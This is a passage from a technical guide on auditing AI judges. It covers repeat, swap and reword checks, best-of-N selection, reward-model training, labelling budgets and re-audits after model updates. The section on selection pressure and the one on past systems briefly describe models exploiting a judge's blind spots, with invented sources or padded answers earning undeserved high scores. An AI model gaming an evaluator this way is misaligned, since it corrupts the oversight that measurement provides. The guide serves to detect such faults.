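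The same problem affects the claim that width measures a document's difficulty. The evidence for this claim is that different judges tend to give wide sets to the same documents, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the four criteria. But judges that give similar scores will tend to have similar widths, however difficult the documents are.

The sets are more useful as a warning about a whole criterion. For fluency, their average width was between 4.76 and 4.99 out of 5, so the judge's score ruled out almost none of the possible ratings.

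### When flagging helps

Flagging works best when a judge's errors come from noise on close calls. On these items the judge favours one verdict only slightly, and a few more runs will usually reveal this. Flags can also save money by directing extra runs to the items that need them. In a simulation with Ding's data, stopping as soon as the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

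Two runs are rarely enough to find the items on which a judge's verdict varies. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged about 80 comparisons ten times at temperature 0. They gave the same verdict every time on 76% to 93% of the items. On the rest, two runs disagreed only 32% to 39% of the time, so a tester who sent each request twice would miss roughly two thirds of the inconsistent items.

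Neutral edits, such as swaps and paraphrases, are safer for flagging errors than edits that add biasing cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added cues such as appeals to authority or popular opinion to the prompt, and the odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high for right verdicts as for wrong ones. A cue that favors the worse answer can flip a right verdict, but it only reinforces a wrong one.

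A judge's stated confidence can catch errors that flips miss. *JEV-as-a-Judge* averaged JEV's probabilities over both orders and sent every pair below 0.9 to a stronger judge. On RewardBench, the escalated pairs made up 25% of the total and contained 82% of JEV's errors. On the harder JudgeBench, they contained 90% of the errors but made up 65% of the total. Averaging the two orders helps most with judges that flip while confident. It raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5's confidence from 0.692 to 0.833 but made almost no difference for JEV.

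Confidence is less reliable at flagging errors when something misleads the judge. JEV's AUROC was 0.84 when the two answers had the same style, but 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. When JEV had to detect false statements in general prose without reference text, it agreed with only 53.5% of the human labels but had an average confidence of 0.91. Its AUROC on that task was 0.498, so reviewing its least confident verdicts would have caught no more errors than reviewing verdicts at random.

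## Checking the judge against downstream outcomes

When a judge is consistently and confidently wrong, its verdicts alone don't reveal the error, but the results of decisions based on them may. Predictive validity is how well the verdicts forecast an outcome measured independently of the judge. For example, a team that uses a judge to choose between computer programs can run the chosen programs, and a team that uses one to decide which chatbot to release can check whether users come back.

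Unlike the utility test of Usami and colleagues, this check doesn't need a labelled better answer for every question. It can also tell a judge from its mirror image, which consistency checks can't do, because reversing every verdict would make the chosen programs fail more often. There are three main designs:

| Design | What the tester measures | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
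|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N | The quality of the answers the judge picks, compared with random picks | Using the judge to pick among similar answers | Whether it holds up under heavier selection, and whether its scores work as absolute grades |
| Training | The performance of a model trained on the judge's scores | Using this judge to train this model with this method | Whether another model would benefit, and whether individual verdicts are right |
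| Ranking systems | Whether systems with higher judge scores do better with users | Using the judge to compare systems of that kind | Whether it can choose between two answers to one question |

### Picking the best of N answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to each question and the judge picks one. The tester measures the quality of the picks, for example by running tests on code, and calculates how much of the available improvement the judge recovered:

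share recovered = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks)

Suppose a randomly picked program passes its tests 40% of the time, and at least one of the N programs passes on 70% of the questions. A perfect judge's picks would then pass 70% of the time. If the actual judge's picks pass 52% of the time, the judge achieves (52 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 12/30, or 0.4, of the possible gain over random picking. A share of 0 means the judge does no better than random picking, and a negative share means it does worse.

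The tester needs to measure only two answers per question to learn whether the judge beats random picking, but must measure all N to find the best possible result. Measuring all N amounts to collecting gold labels for that sample, so the design makes most sense when a team can measure outcomes on some tasks and wants evidence about similar tasks where it can't. The sample also has to be fairly large. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error on the judge's 52% is about ten percentage points, a third of the available gain.

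### Why a high correlation can hide bad choices

Teams often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a large set of answers. This can be misleading if they plan to use the judge for selection. Suppose it scores two answers to each of two questions:

| | Real quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, answer A | 90 | 80 |
| Question 1, answer B | 80 | 90 |
| Question 2, answer A | 40 | 30 |
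| Question 2, answer B | 30 | 40 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.92, yet the judge picks the worse answer both times. Its picks average 55 in quality, compared with 60 for random picks and 65 for the best possible picks, so the share recovered is −1.

We can split each score into the average for its question and the answer's distance from that average. The judge in the example correctly scores the answers to question 1 higher than those to question 2, which produces the high correlation. But a question's average is the same for all its candidate answers, so it doesn't affect which one is selected. Only the correlation between the distances, called the within-question correlation, matters for selection.

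Landesberg measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers of broadly similar quality. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts. The overall correlation was higher because 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking, and recovered 21% of the available gain.

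Under ideal conditions, the share recovered equals the within-question correlation. Suppose quality and scores are both normally distributed within each question, measured in standard deviations from the question's average, and have a correlation of ρ. An answer with score s then has an expected quality of ρs. Let m be the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of N answers has an average quality of m. The answer with the highest score has an average score of m, so its average quality is ρm. A random pick has an average quality of 0, so the share recovered is ρm/m = ρ for any N.

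Real scores have ties and uneven errors, but the approximation worked well for five judges that Landesberg tested on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-question correlation | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

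Both the correlation and the share depend on the candidates. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to every prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share from 0.21 to 0.67. In practice, all the candidates usually come from one model, which makes judging harder. In a pilot of this kind, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but recovered only 0.02 of the gain. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the 0.02 is very uncertain, but it is a good reason to test a judge on the candidates it will actually judge.

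Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help with selection, because the same answer still wins. When Landesberg tried this on all five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the share recovered hardly changed.

Asking the judge to compare answers directly instead of scoring them separately removed most of GPT-5's ties but had mixed results. With two candidates per prompt, it raised the share from 0.21 to 0.61. With four candidates and every pair compared, it lowered the share from 0.26 to 0.12 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.80 to 0.69 for GPT-5. The four-candidate tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. The 0.80 is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 0.21 in the main experiment, and Landesberg doesn't explain the gap. I would not treat any of these shares as a general property of the model.

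### Training on the judge's scores

A judge can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. The tester then measures the trained model.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, where each question had its own list of criteria. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B. Their training method compares the scores of eight answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all eight get the same score.

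Zhang and colleagues first compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence, since 16 coin tosses give at least ten heads 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings won seven of eight comparisons, even though they made the judge less accurate in all four settings where this was measured. Ratings probably won because they produced fewer ties, so more questions could contribute to training.

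Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate judging and useful judging don't always go together. That is plausible, but their accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Three AI models supplied the reference verdicts, and ratings and true-or-false verdicts had different accuracy formulas. A rating that is one point off still earns 0.9 of the credit for a correct answer, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

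The order of the judge's output made a clearer difference. Asking for the verdict before the explanation produced the best or joint best model in 12 of 16 settings, compared with three each for the reverse order and for no explanation. The advantage was largest with the smaller judge, perhaps because a bad explanation can lead a weak judge to a bad verdict. The 16 settings share models and judges, so their results are not independent, but a team could reasonably try this order first.

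*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) studied whether accuracy on its labelled benchmark predicts success in selection and in training. Most of the judges tested were reward models, which learn from human or AI preferences to give each answer a score. For selection, a small model, Tulu 3 8B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and each reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the picks. A high correlation is easier to reach when the models range from poor to excellent, as with the correlations between consistency and accuracy.

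The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very inaccurate reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. The models trained with these roughly matched a version of Tulu that scored 60.3 after developers trained it directly on preference data.

Some of the most accurate reward models even did badly. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base from the model in training, such as a Llama chat model instead of Tulu. They also dropped when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to copy the recipe of a good reward model rather than download the model itself. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among the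 top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

A failed training run is thus hard to interpret, because the judge may be bad, it may suit another model, or the training settings may be wrong. A successful run may also depend partly on using the outcome measure to choose the best version of the model. Malik and colleagues report the best saved version of each trained model, which a team that couldn't measure outcomes would not have been able to identify.

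### Ranking whole systems

The third design compares the judge's ranking of several systems with what happens when people use them. An example is the comparison of AlpacaEval rankings with Chatbot Arena votes, described under transitivity. A company could do the same with its own past releases, using measures such as how often users returned or had to ask again.

Averaging over many questions removes much of a judge's random error, so a judge that is poor at choosing between two answers may still rank systems well. Landesberg suggests that overall correlation is often a suitable measure for this purpose. I think it is less suitable when every system answers the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions cancels out here too. The accuracy of the ranking depends on whether the judge's average error is the same for every system, which overall correlation doesn't measure.

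In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used GPT-4.1-nano to score five systems on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5's scores as the outcome. GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much per score, so a team would normally want to buy only a few of its scores. Landesberg and Narayan collected GPT-5's scores for every answer so that they could check their results, but in most runs they used only 5% to 50% of them to learn to predict GPT-5's score from GPT-4.1-nano's score and the length of the answer. They then used this method to predict GPT-5's score for every answer.

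With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the answers and the full set of prompts, this method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. The average over smaller samples and other fractions was 94%, compared with 90.9% for the raw scores. The conversion mattered much more for estimating how good each system was than for ranking them. Confidence intervals from the raw scores never contained the true average, because they allowed for sampling error but not for the judge's bias. With the conversion and a suitable correction, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

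The 99% is less impressive than it looks. The five systems form ten pairs, but four of those pairs are easy because they include a system that gave deliberately bad answers. Two of the other systems differed only in their random seed. Apart from the pair those two form, the remaining five pairs contain just three distinct comparisons.

This design generally includes too few systems to estimate the correlation precisely. If a judge's scores and user results have a correlation of 0.80 across five systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 20 systems, it still runs from 0.55 to 0.92. Adding more questions per system doesn't solve this, because the correlation is calculated across systems. A company that has released four chatbots can find out whether its judge would have made a bad mistake, but it can't establish much more.

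A judge's good record with past systems may also fail to carry over to a new one. Suppose stronger chatbots have written longer answers, so a judge that favors long answers has ranked them correctly. If a new chatbot pads its answers, the judge will score it higher even though its users are less satisfied. Landesberg and Narayan compare this to the "surrogate paradox" in medicine, where a treatment harms the patient even though it improves a test result that usually goes with better health.

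To guard against this, they recommend collecting 50 to 200 outcome scores for each new system and checking whether the converted scores are right on average. The conversion passed for three of the four systems they checked. For the fourth, which was deliberately bad, it overstated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on code, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065. Checking only averages can miss errors that cancel out.

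A good overall result doesn't validate a judge's separate scores for accuracy, tone or safety. Zhu cites work by Chang and colleagues in which a judge could pass an overall test of agreement while claims about individual dimensions failed.

### When the outcome shares the judge's faults

An outcome measure is useful only if it can show that the judge is wrong. User votes may not show this, because people, like judges, can prefer answers for surface features such as length. A team that suspects such a bias needs an outcome measure that the surface feature alone can't improve. In a tutoring system, for example, students might rate an explanation highly because it sounds clear, but an explanation that only sounds clear is less likely to raise their marks on a later test.

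The problem is worse when another AI judge measures the outcome, as in much of the research described here. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B grade the trained models using the same kind of criteria as the judge. If the criteria left out something important, neither the judge nor the grader would penalise its absence. Landesberg and Narayan write about user satisfaction, but in their main experiment they predict GPT-5's judgments and use no data from users.

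Landesberg used the reference scores supplied with the dataset. The prompts and systems match those in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, so the scores probably came from GPT-5 too. If so, GPT-5's low share in the main experiment partly reflects disagreement between two sets of scores from the same model, and GPT-5.2 may have ranked first among the five judges partly because it is related to GPT-5. The source of the scores affects the ranking of the judges but not the argument about within-question correlation.

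### Selection pressure

Choosing the highest score from many answers also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose one answer in 100 contains something that makes the judge give it top marks undeservedly, such as an invented but impressive source. A check on ordinary answers would find this fault only 1% of the time. If the judge picks from N answers, it will choose a faulty one whenever there is one among them, with probability

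1 − 0.99^N

A judge that looks excellent on a random sample can therefore still make a bad choice on 4% of questions when N = 4 and 33% when N = 40. Training can exploit a judge's errors much more than selection does, because the model learns to produce whatever earns high scores. Landesberg's results cover a single round of selection with a fixed judge, so they don't show what would happen under training.

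Zhang and colleagues tried larger values of N, with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B as judges. The average improvement over a single answer grew from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 points at N = 40, with no sign that the judges' mistakes were outweighing the gains. This is encouraging, but an AI model graded the chosen answers using the criteria that the judges had seen, so a fault that the criteria didn't cover could have gone unnoticed. In a further experiment, the judge gave feedback and the model revised its answer. The grader was a GPT-OSS model, but Qwen's feedback led to larger improvements than GPT-OSS-20B's in every comparison, which rules out simple favouritism towards a related model.

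The same judges were less dependable when they chose between unfinished answers. In beam search, a model writes several possible continuations, the judge keeps the most promising ones, and the process repeats. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 on the science questions without any search. When GPT-OSS-20B chose one of four continuations at each step, the score fell to 40.5, and even with 20 continuations it reached only 51.0. Yet the same judge improved the model's results when choosing between finished answers. Success in one use is weak evidence of success in another, even when the judge, the model and the questions stay the same.

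### Slow feedback

Tests on code finish in seconds, but user outcomes can take months to measure. By then the provider may have replaced the judge model, or the team may have changed the judge's prompt, so the results apply to a judge no longer in use. If the team saved the answers, it can check whether the current judge makes the same choices. In the meantime, the team can use faster measures, such as whether a user rephrases the question, but someone has to check that these predict the slower outcomes.

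The team also sees outcomes only for what it released. If it always follows the judge, it never learns how the rejected answers or systems would have done, so the outcome data won't show when the judge rejects good ones. Where a poor answer does little harm, the team can give a small share of users a randomly chosen answer instead of the judge's pick. These users' outcomes provide the random baseline in the best-of-N formula, and comparing them with other users' outcomes shows whether the judge's picks are still better than random ones.

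## Combining the checks into a validation report

A team should usually start with the checks that take the least effort and leave user outcomes and gold labels until last. A judge that fails an early check may need a new prompt, and any results collected with the old prompt would then no longer apply.

### The order of the checks

Before the first call, the team should write down the claim it wants to make and the result that would count against it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends naming the level of the decision, such as a single answer or a whole system, before even choosing the judge. The checks can then follow in this order:

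1. Pilot the judge on about 30 items, with three to five runs each. This gives a first estimate of the noise and catches malformed replies before they spoil a large run.
2. Repeat the requests on the full sample. The next checks count changed verdicts, and the tester needs to know how many would have changed anyway.
3. Swap the answers. Order can distort every other pairwise result, so from here on the team collects verdicts in both orders.
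4. Reword the instruction and reformat the answers. The tester can now separate the effect of wording from noise and order.
5. Count cycles, using verdicts averaged over both orders. Without the averaging, order effects alone could produce cycles.
6. Inspect the verdict distribution. This needs no new calls, and it shows whether the judge was consistent only because it rarely discriminated.
7. Plant real errors. People have to verify the edits, so this step is worth the effort only for judges that discriminate.
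8. Compare the verdicts with an outcome. The team can start collecting outcomes earlier, but they usually arrive late.
9. Label a small sample. By now the team knows which verdicts are consistent, which helps it choose the sample. The prompt should also be final, because labels that helped to tune a prompt can't confirm that it works.

A pointwise judge skips steps 3 and 5. If the team changes the prompt along the way, it should return to step 1, since a change that cures one fault can cause another. (The strict instructions to ignore citations, for example, turned correct verdicts into ties.)

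Labeling comes last for practical reasons, but it is the step a team should be least willing to skip. If the team's experts can label 100 items in an afternoon, doing so is probably more useful than a thorough search for cycles.

### One audit, three judges

Suppose a software company wants a judge to choose between two answers from its support chatbot. One answer in each of 1,000 pairs is better. The company tests three judges:

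- The noisy judge usually picks the better answer, but its verdicts vary on close pairs.
- The length judge picks the longer answer.
- The tying judge calls almost everything a tie.

The table adds a fourth, the outdated judge, which is stable and mostly right but treats a feature that became free last year as available only to paying customers. All the numbers are invented.

| Check | Noisy | Length | Tying | Outdated | Exposes |
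|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes on a repeat | 24% | 1% | 3% | 4% | Noisy |
| Verdict changes after a swap | 25% | 1% | 4% | 6% | Noisy |
| Verdict changes after rewording | 26% | 1% | 4% | 5% | Noisy |
| Cyclic triples | 8% | 0% | 0% | 1% | Noisy |
| Ties | 0% | 1% | 94% | 4% | Tying |
| Prefers the original to a version with a step missing | 84% | 97% | 9% | 95% | Tying |
| Prefers the original to a version with one fact changed | 81% | 5% | 7% | 94% | Length, tying |
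| Prefers the original to a version with a false sentence added | 83% | 3% | 8% | 96% | Length, tying |
| Problems solved by the judge's picks (random picks: 60%) | 68% | 61% | 60% | 70% | Length, tying |
| Wrong verdicts against gold labels | 17% | 45% | 95% | 10% | All four |

If the company stopped after the fourth row, it would reject the noisy judge and keep the length judge or the tying judge. But the noisy judge's verdicts change about as often when a run is repeated as they do after a swap or a rewording, so nearly all its inconsistency is random error, which voting over repeated runs reduces. If it picks the better answer 95% of the time on 60% of the pairs and 65% of the time on the rest, its accuracy is 83% for a single run and about 90% for a majority vote of five.

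The length judge is the best at detecting missing steps, so it would have looked like the best choice if the sensitivity test had only deleted content. But when the tester adds a false sentence, the length judge almost always prefers the damaged version. Adding harmless padding in step 4 would have revealed this problem sooner.

No label-free check exposes the outdated judge. It makes the same mistake on every run, in either order and under any wording. A planted error would reveal the mistake only if the tester knew the rule had changed and thought to test it. The outcome check is too imprecise to detect it. The mistake affects about 5% of pairs, and correcting it would solve roughly one more problem per 100 customers, but with 1,000 customers per judge, the margin of error on the difference between two judges is about four percentage points.

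Only correct labels will expose the mistake, so the labellers need the current documentation. A labeller who applies the old rule from memory would agree with the judge.

### Spending a small labelling budget

Suppose the company can collect 100 labels for the outdated judge. The judge's verdict changed in at least one of the repeat, swap and reword checks on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, and stayed the same throughout on the other 900. The company should use at least some of the labels on the 900, because it can't find the errors there any other way. The 100 inconsistent pairs probably have the highest error rate, but the company already knows that those verdicts are doubtful.

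It should therefore draw a random sample from each group separately. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, no widely adopted method exists for deciding how many items people should review. Once the total is fixed, though, a standard rule called Neyman allocation divides it. Each group gets labels in proportion to

size of group × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is a guess at its error rate. With guesses of 6% for the consistent pairs and 50% for the inconsistent ones, this gives 900 × 0.24 = 214 and 100 × 0.50 = 50, or about 80 labels and 20.

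Suppose 5 of the 80 consistent verdicts and 9 of the 20 inconsistent ones turn out to be wrong. The overall error rate is not 14 out of 100, because the inconsistent pairs are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its size gives

0.9 × 5/80 + 0.1 × 9/20 = 0.056 + 0.045 = 10%

with a margin of error of about five points. More than half of the estimated errors are in the consistent group. Someone should also read the five consistent errors, because if four concern the same feature, the company has found the outdated rule.

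In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.46 when each got a number proportional to its size. With Neyman allocation, using the true error rates, the error was 2.41 points, so a team that doesn't know the error rates loses little by allocating labels in proportion to group size.

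If a random sample contains no errors, the team can still put an upper limit on the true error rate. With a true error rate e, the chance of drawing n items without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 5% and n = 60, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A team that finds no errors in 60 items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. In general, the limit is about 3/n, so the team needs 300 error-free items to show that the rate is below 1%. A single error among the 60 raises the limit to about 8%.

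The bound covers only the group that the sample came from. If the 60 clean items all came from the consistent 90%, the inconsistent 10% could still all be wrong, and the overall limit is 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. Limits for single topics are even looser because each topic has fewer cases. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) checks judges of regulatory compliance against 49 labelled cases spread over five criteria, or about ten per criterion. Even if the ten cases for one criterion were a random sample and the judge made no errors on them, its error rate on that criterion could be as high as 26%.

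Labels can also correct a judge's pass rate. If a judge accepts 98% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, and passes 80% of a system's answers, the share that is really good is

(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 69%

This correction rarely saves labels. Choi and Kuai's team had eight models check each other's exam answers, which made 56 pairings. Only six pairings would have needed fewer labels with a corrected judge than with direct labelling of a random sample of answers, and none would have on a second test with images. A company that wants one pass rate for one system may therefore do better to use its 100 labels to estimate the rate directly, without the judge. The judge is more useful when the company has many systems or versions to compare.

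### Published guidance

Four published schemes cover parts of this process. Norman and colleagues propose a five-step minimum protocol, and Zhu proposes four lines to print beside a judge's results. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues, who did the study of finance questions, propose three figures for teams that accept verdicts because the verdicts are consistent.

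| Scheme | What to do or report | Parts that need gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step protocol | 1. Chance-corrected agreement beside raw agreement. 2. Position bias from both orders. 3. Stability over at least three runs at temperature 0, without caching. 4. Results on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. 5. If stability exceeds 0.95, a check that position bias is below 0.10. | 1 and 4 |
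| Four reporting lines | 1. The size and spread of the batch beside any reliability coefficient. 2. The same coefficient computed on gold verdicts. 3. The dependability index under its own name, never compared with an accuracy. 4. Rates of false acceptance and false rejection, overall and for each checklist line. | 2, 4 and part of 1 |
| Questionnaire | 45 questions on five cards: context, criteria, prototype, final setup and evaluation. | Depends on the tests chosen |
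| Three disclosure fields | 1. The error rate among accepted verdicts. 2. The share of all errors that are among them. 3. The share of those errors for which every variant gave the same wrong answer. | All three |

The five-step protocol is the easiest to follow because it specifies tests and a limit. The length judge would pass steps 2, 3 and 5, so only the labelled benchmarks could catch it, and a public benchmark may not resemble the team's own material. In Norman and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another. The limit of 0.10 is also generous, since a bias of that size could move a new system's win rate from 47% to 67% in the earlier example of order effects. The protocol has no test of rewording and no planted errors, and it fixes the temperature at 0 even if the judge will run at another setting.

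Zhu's lines suit a checklist judge with a pass mark. The fourth is the most useful because it shows the direction of the errors and which checklist items to rewrite. Zhu also provides a decision table that lists, for each question about a judge, the statistic that answers it and a tempting but unsuitable alternative. A team without labels can still vary the wording, and should describe any other coefficient as a property of the judge, the answers and the checklist together. Neither the lines nor the table covers order effects, planted errors or outcomes.

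The *LLJ Cards* are much broader and include questions that the other schemes leave out, such as who will read the results, whose values the criteria reflect and whether anyone should measure the concept at all. They also recommend a pilot with both random and difficult cases. But the questions on testing are only whether the team has tested the judge for validity and for reliability, with no required tests or pass marks. The supporting text recommends several kinds of test, but a team could answer "yes" to the reliability question after running only repeats.

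The three disclosure fields address errors among consistent verdicts, which the other fields mostly miss. For the outdated judge, the first two would be about 6% and 56%. The second is hard to interpret without the share of verdicts accepted, which is not one of the fields. If a filter accepts 99% of verdicts, most of the errors will be among them even if the filter works well. The third adds little when there are only a few variants.

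None of the four specifies how many labels a team needs, and neither does *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to validate judges against human judgments on a representative sample, and to keep the judge's logs, model version and settings.

### What the evidence allows a team to write

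The wording of a claim should name the judge, the material and the check. For the outdated judge, the company could write:

- After consistency checks alone: "On 1,000 pairs of support answers, the judge repeated its verdict on 96% and kept it after a swap on 94%. We have not tested whether its verdicts are correct." It should not call the judge accurate or validated.
- After sensitivity tests: "The judge preferred the original answer in 94 of 100 pairs in which we had changed one fact." It should add the results for the other planted errors and for harmless edits. It should not write that the judge detects 94% of factual errors, because the chatbot's own errors may be harder to spot.
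- After labels: "Compared with specialists' labels on a random sample of 100 pairs, weighted by group, about 10% of the judge's verdicts were wrong (95% interval: 5% to 15%). Several errors concerned one feature."

Each statement also needs to include the number of malformed replies and how the team counted them. In Zhu's experiment, pass-or-fail decisions were 92.8% accurate when malformed replies were excluded, but 79.5% accurate when they were counted as errors.

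### When to run the audit again

A new model version needs a new audit, even if the provider describes it as a small update. In Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, agreement with human scores changed measurably in four of five updates. Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that after an update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score, and 59% of the selected top 30% changed. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so a team that read only those would have missed the problem.

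Zhang and Yang suggest a quick audit of a new judge, using about 200 calls on a fixed set of items. If the scores have bunched together, the team should not use the new judge. Otherwise, if the ranking of the items has changed by more than noise would explain, it should score everything again. If only the average has moved, it can adjust the scale. They set the thresholds after seeing most of their data and tried them on only two later updates, so the exact thresholds are less dependable than the order of the checks.

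A new prompt also needs a new audit, even when the only change is text added by software. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge's labels changed overnight although the researchers had changed nothing. The likely cause was an automatic update to the command-line program, which had started adding about 520 tokens before their instructions.

*PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when users behave differently or a company changes its policies, which is how the outdated judge went wrong. Results from one domain, good or bad, may also not carry over to another. The Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good work from bad in code reviews.

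For a new model or prompt, the team can reuse its verified edits and labelled items, so the second audit needs little beyond new calls to the judge. To make this possible, the team should keep some labelled items out of prompt tuning. A new domain needs fresh items, edits and labels. A new use, such as applying a pass mark instead of ranking answers, may need only a different analysis of the same labels.
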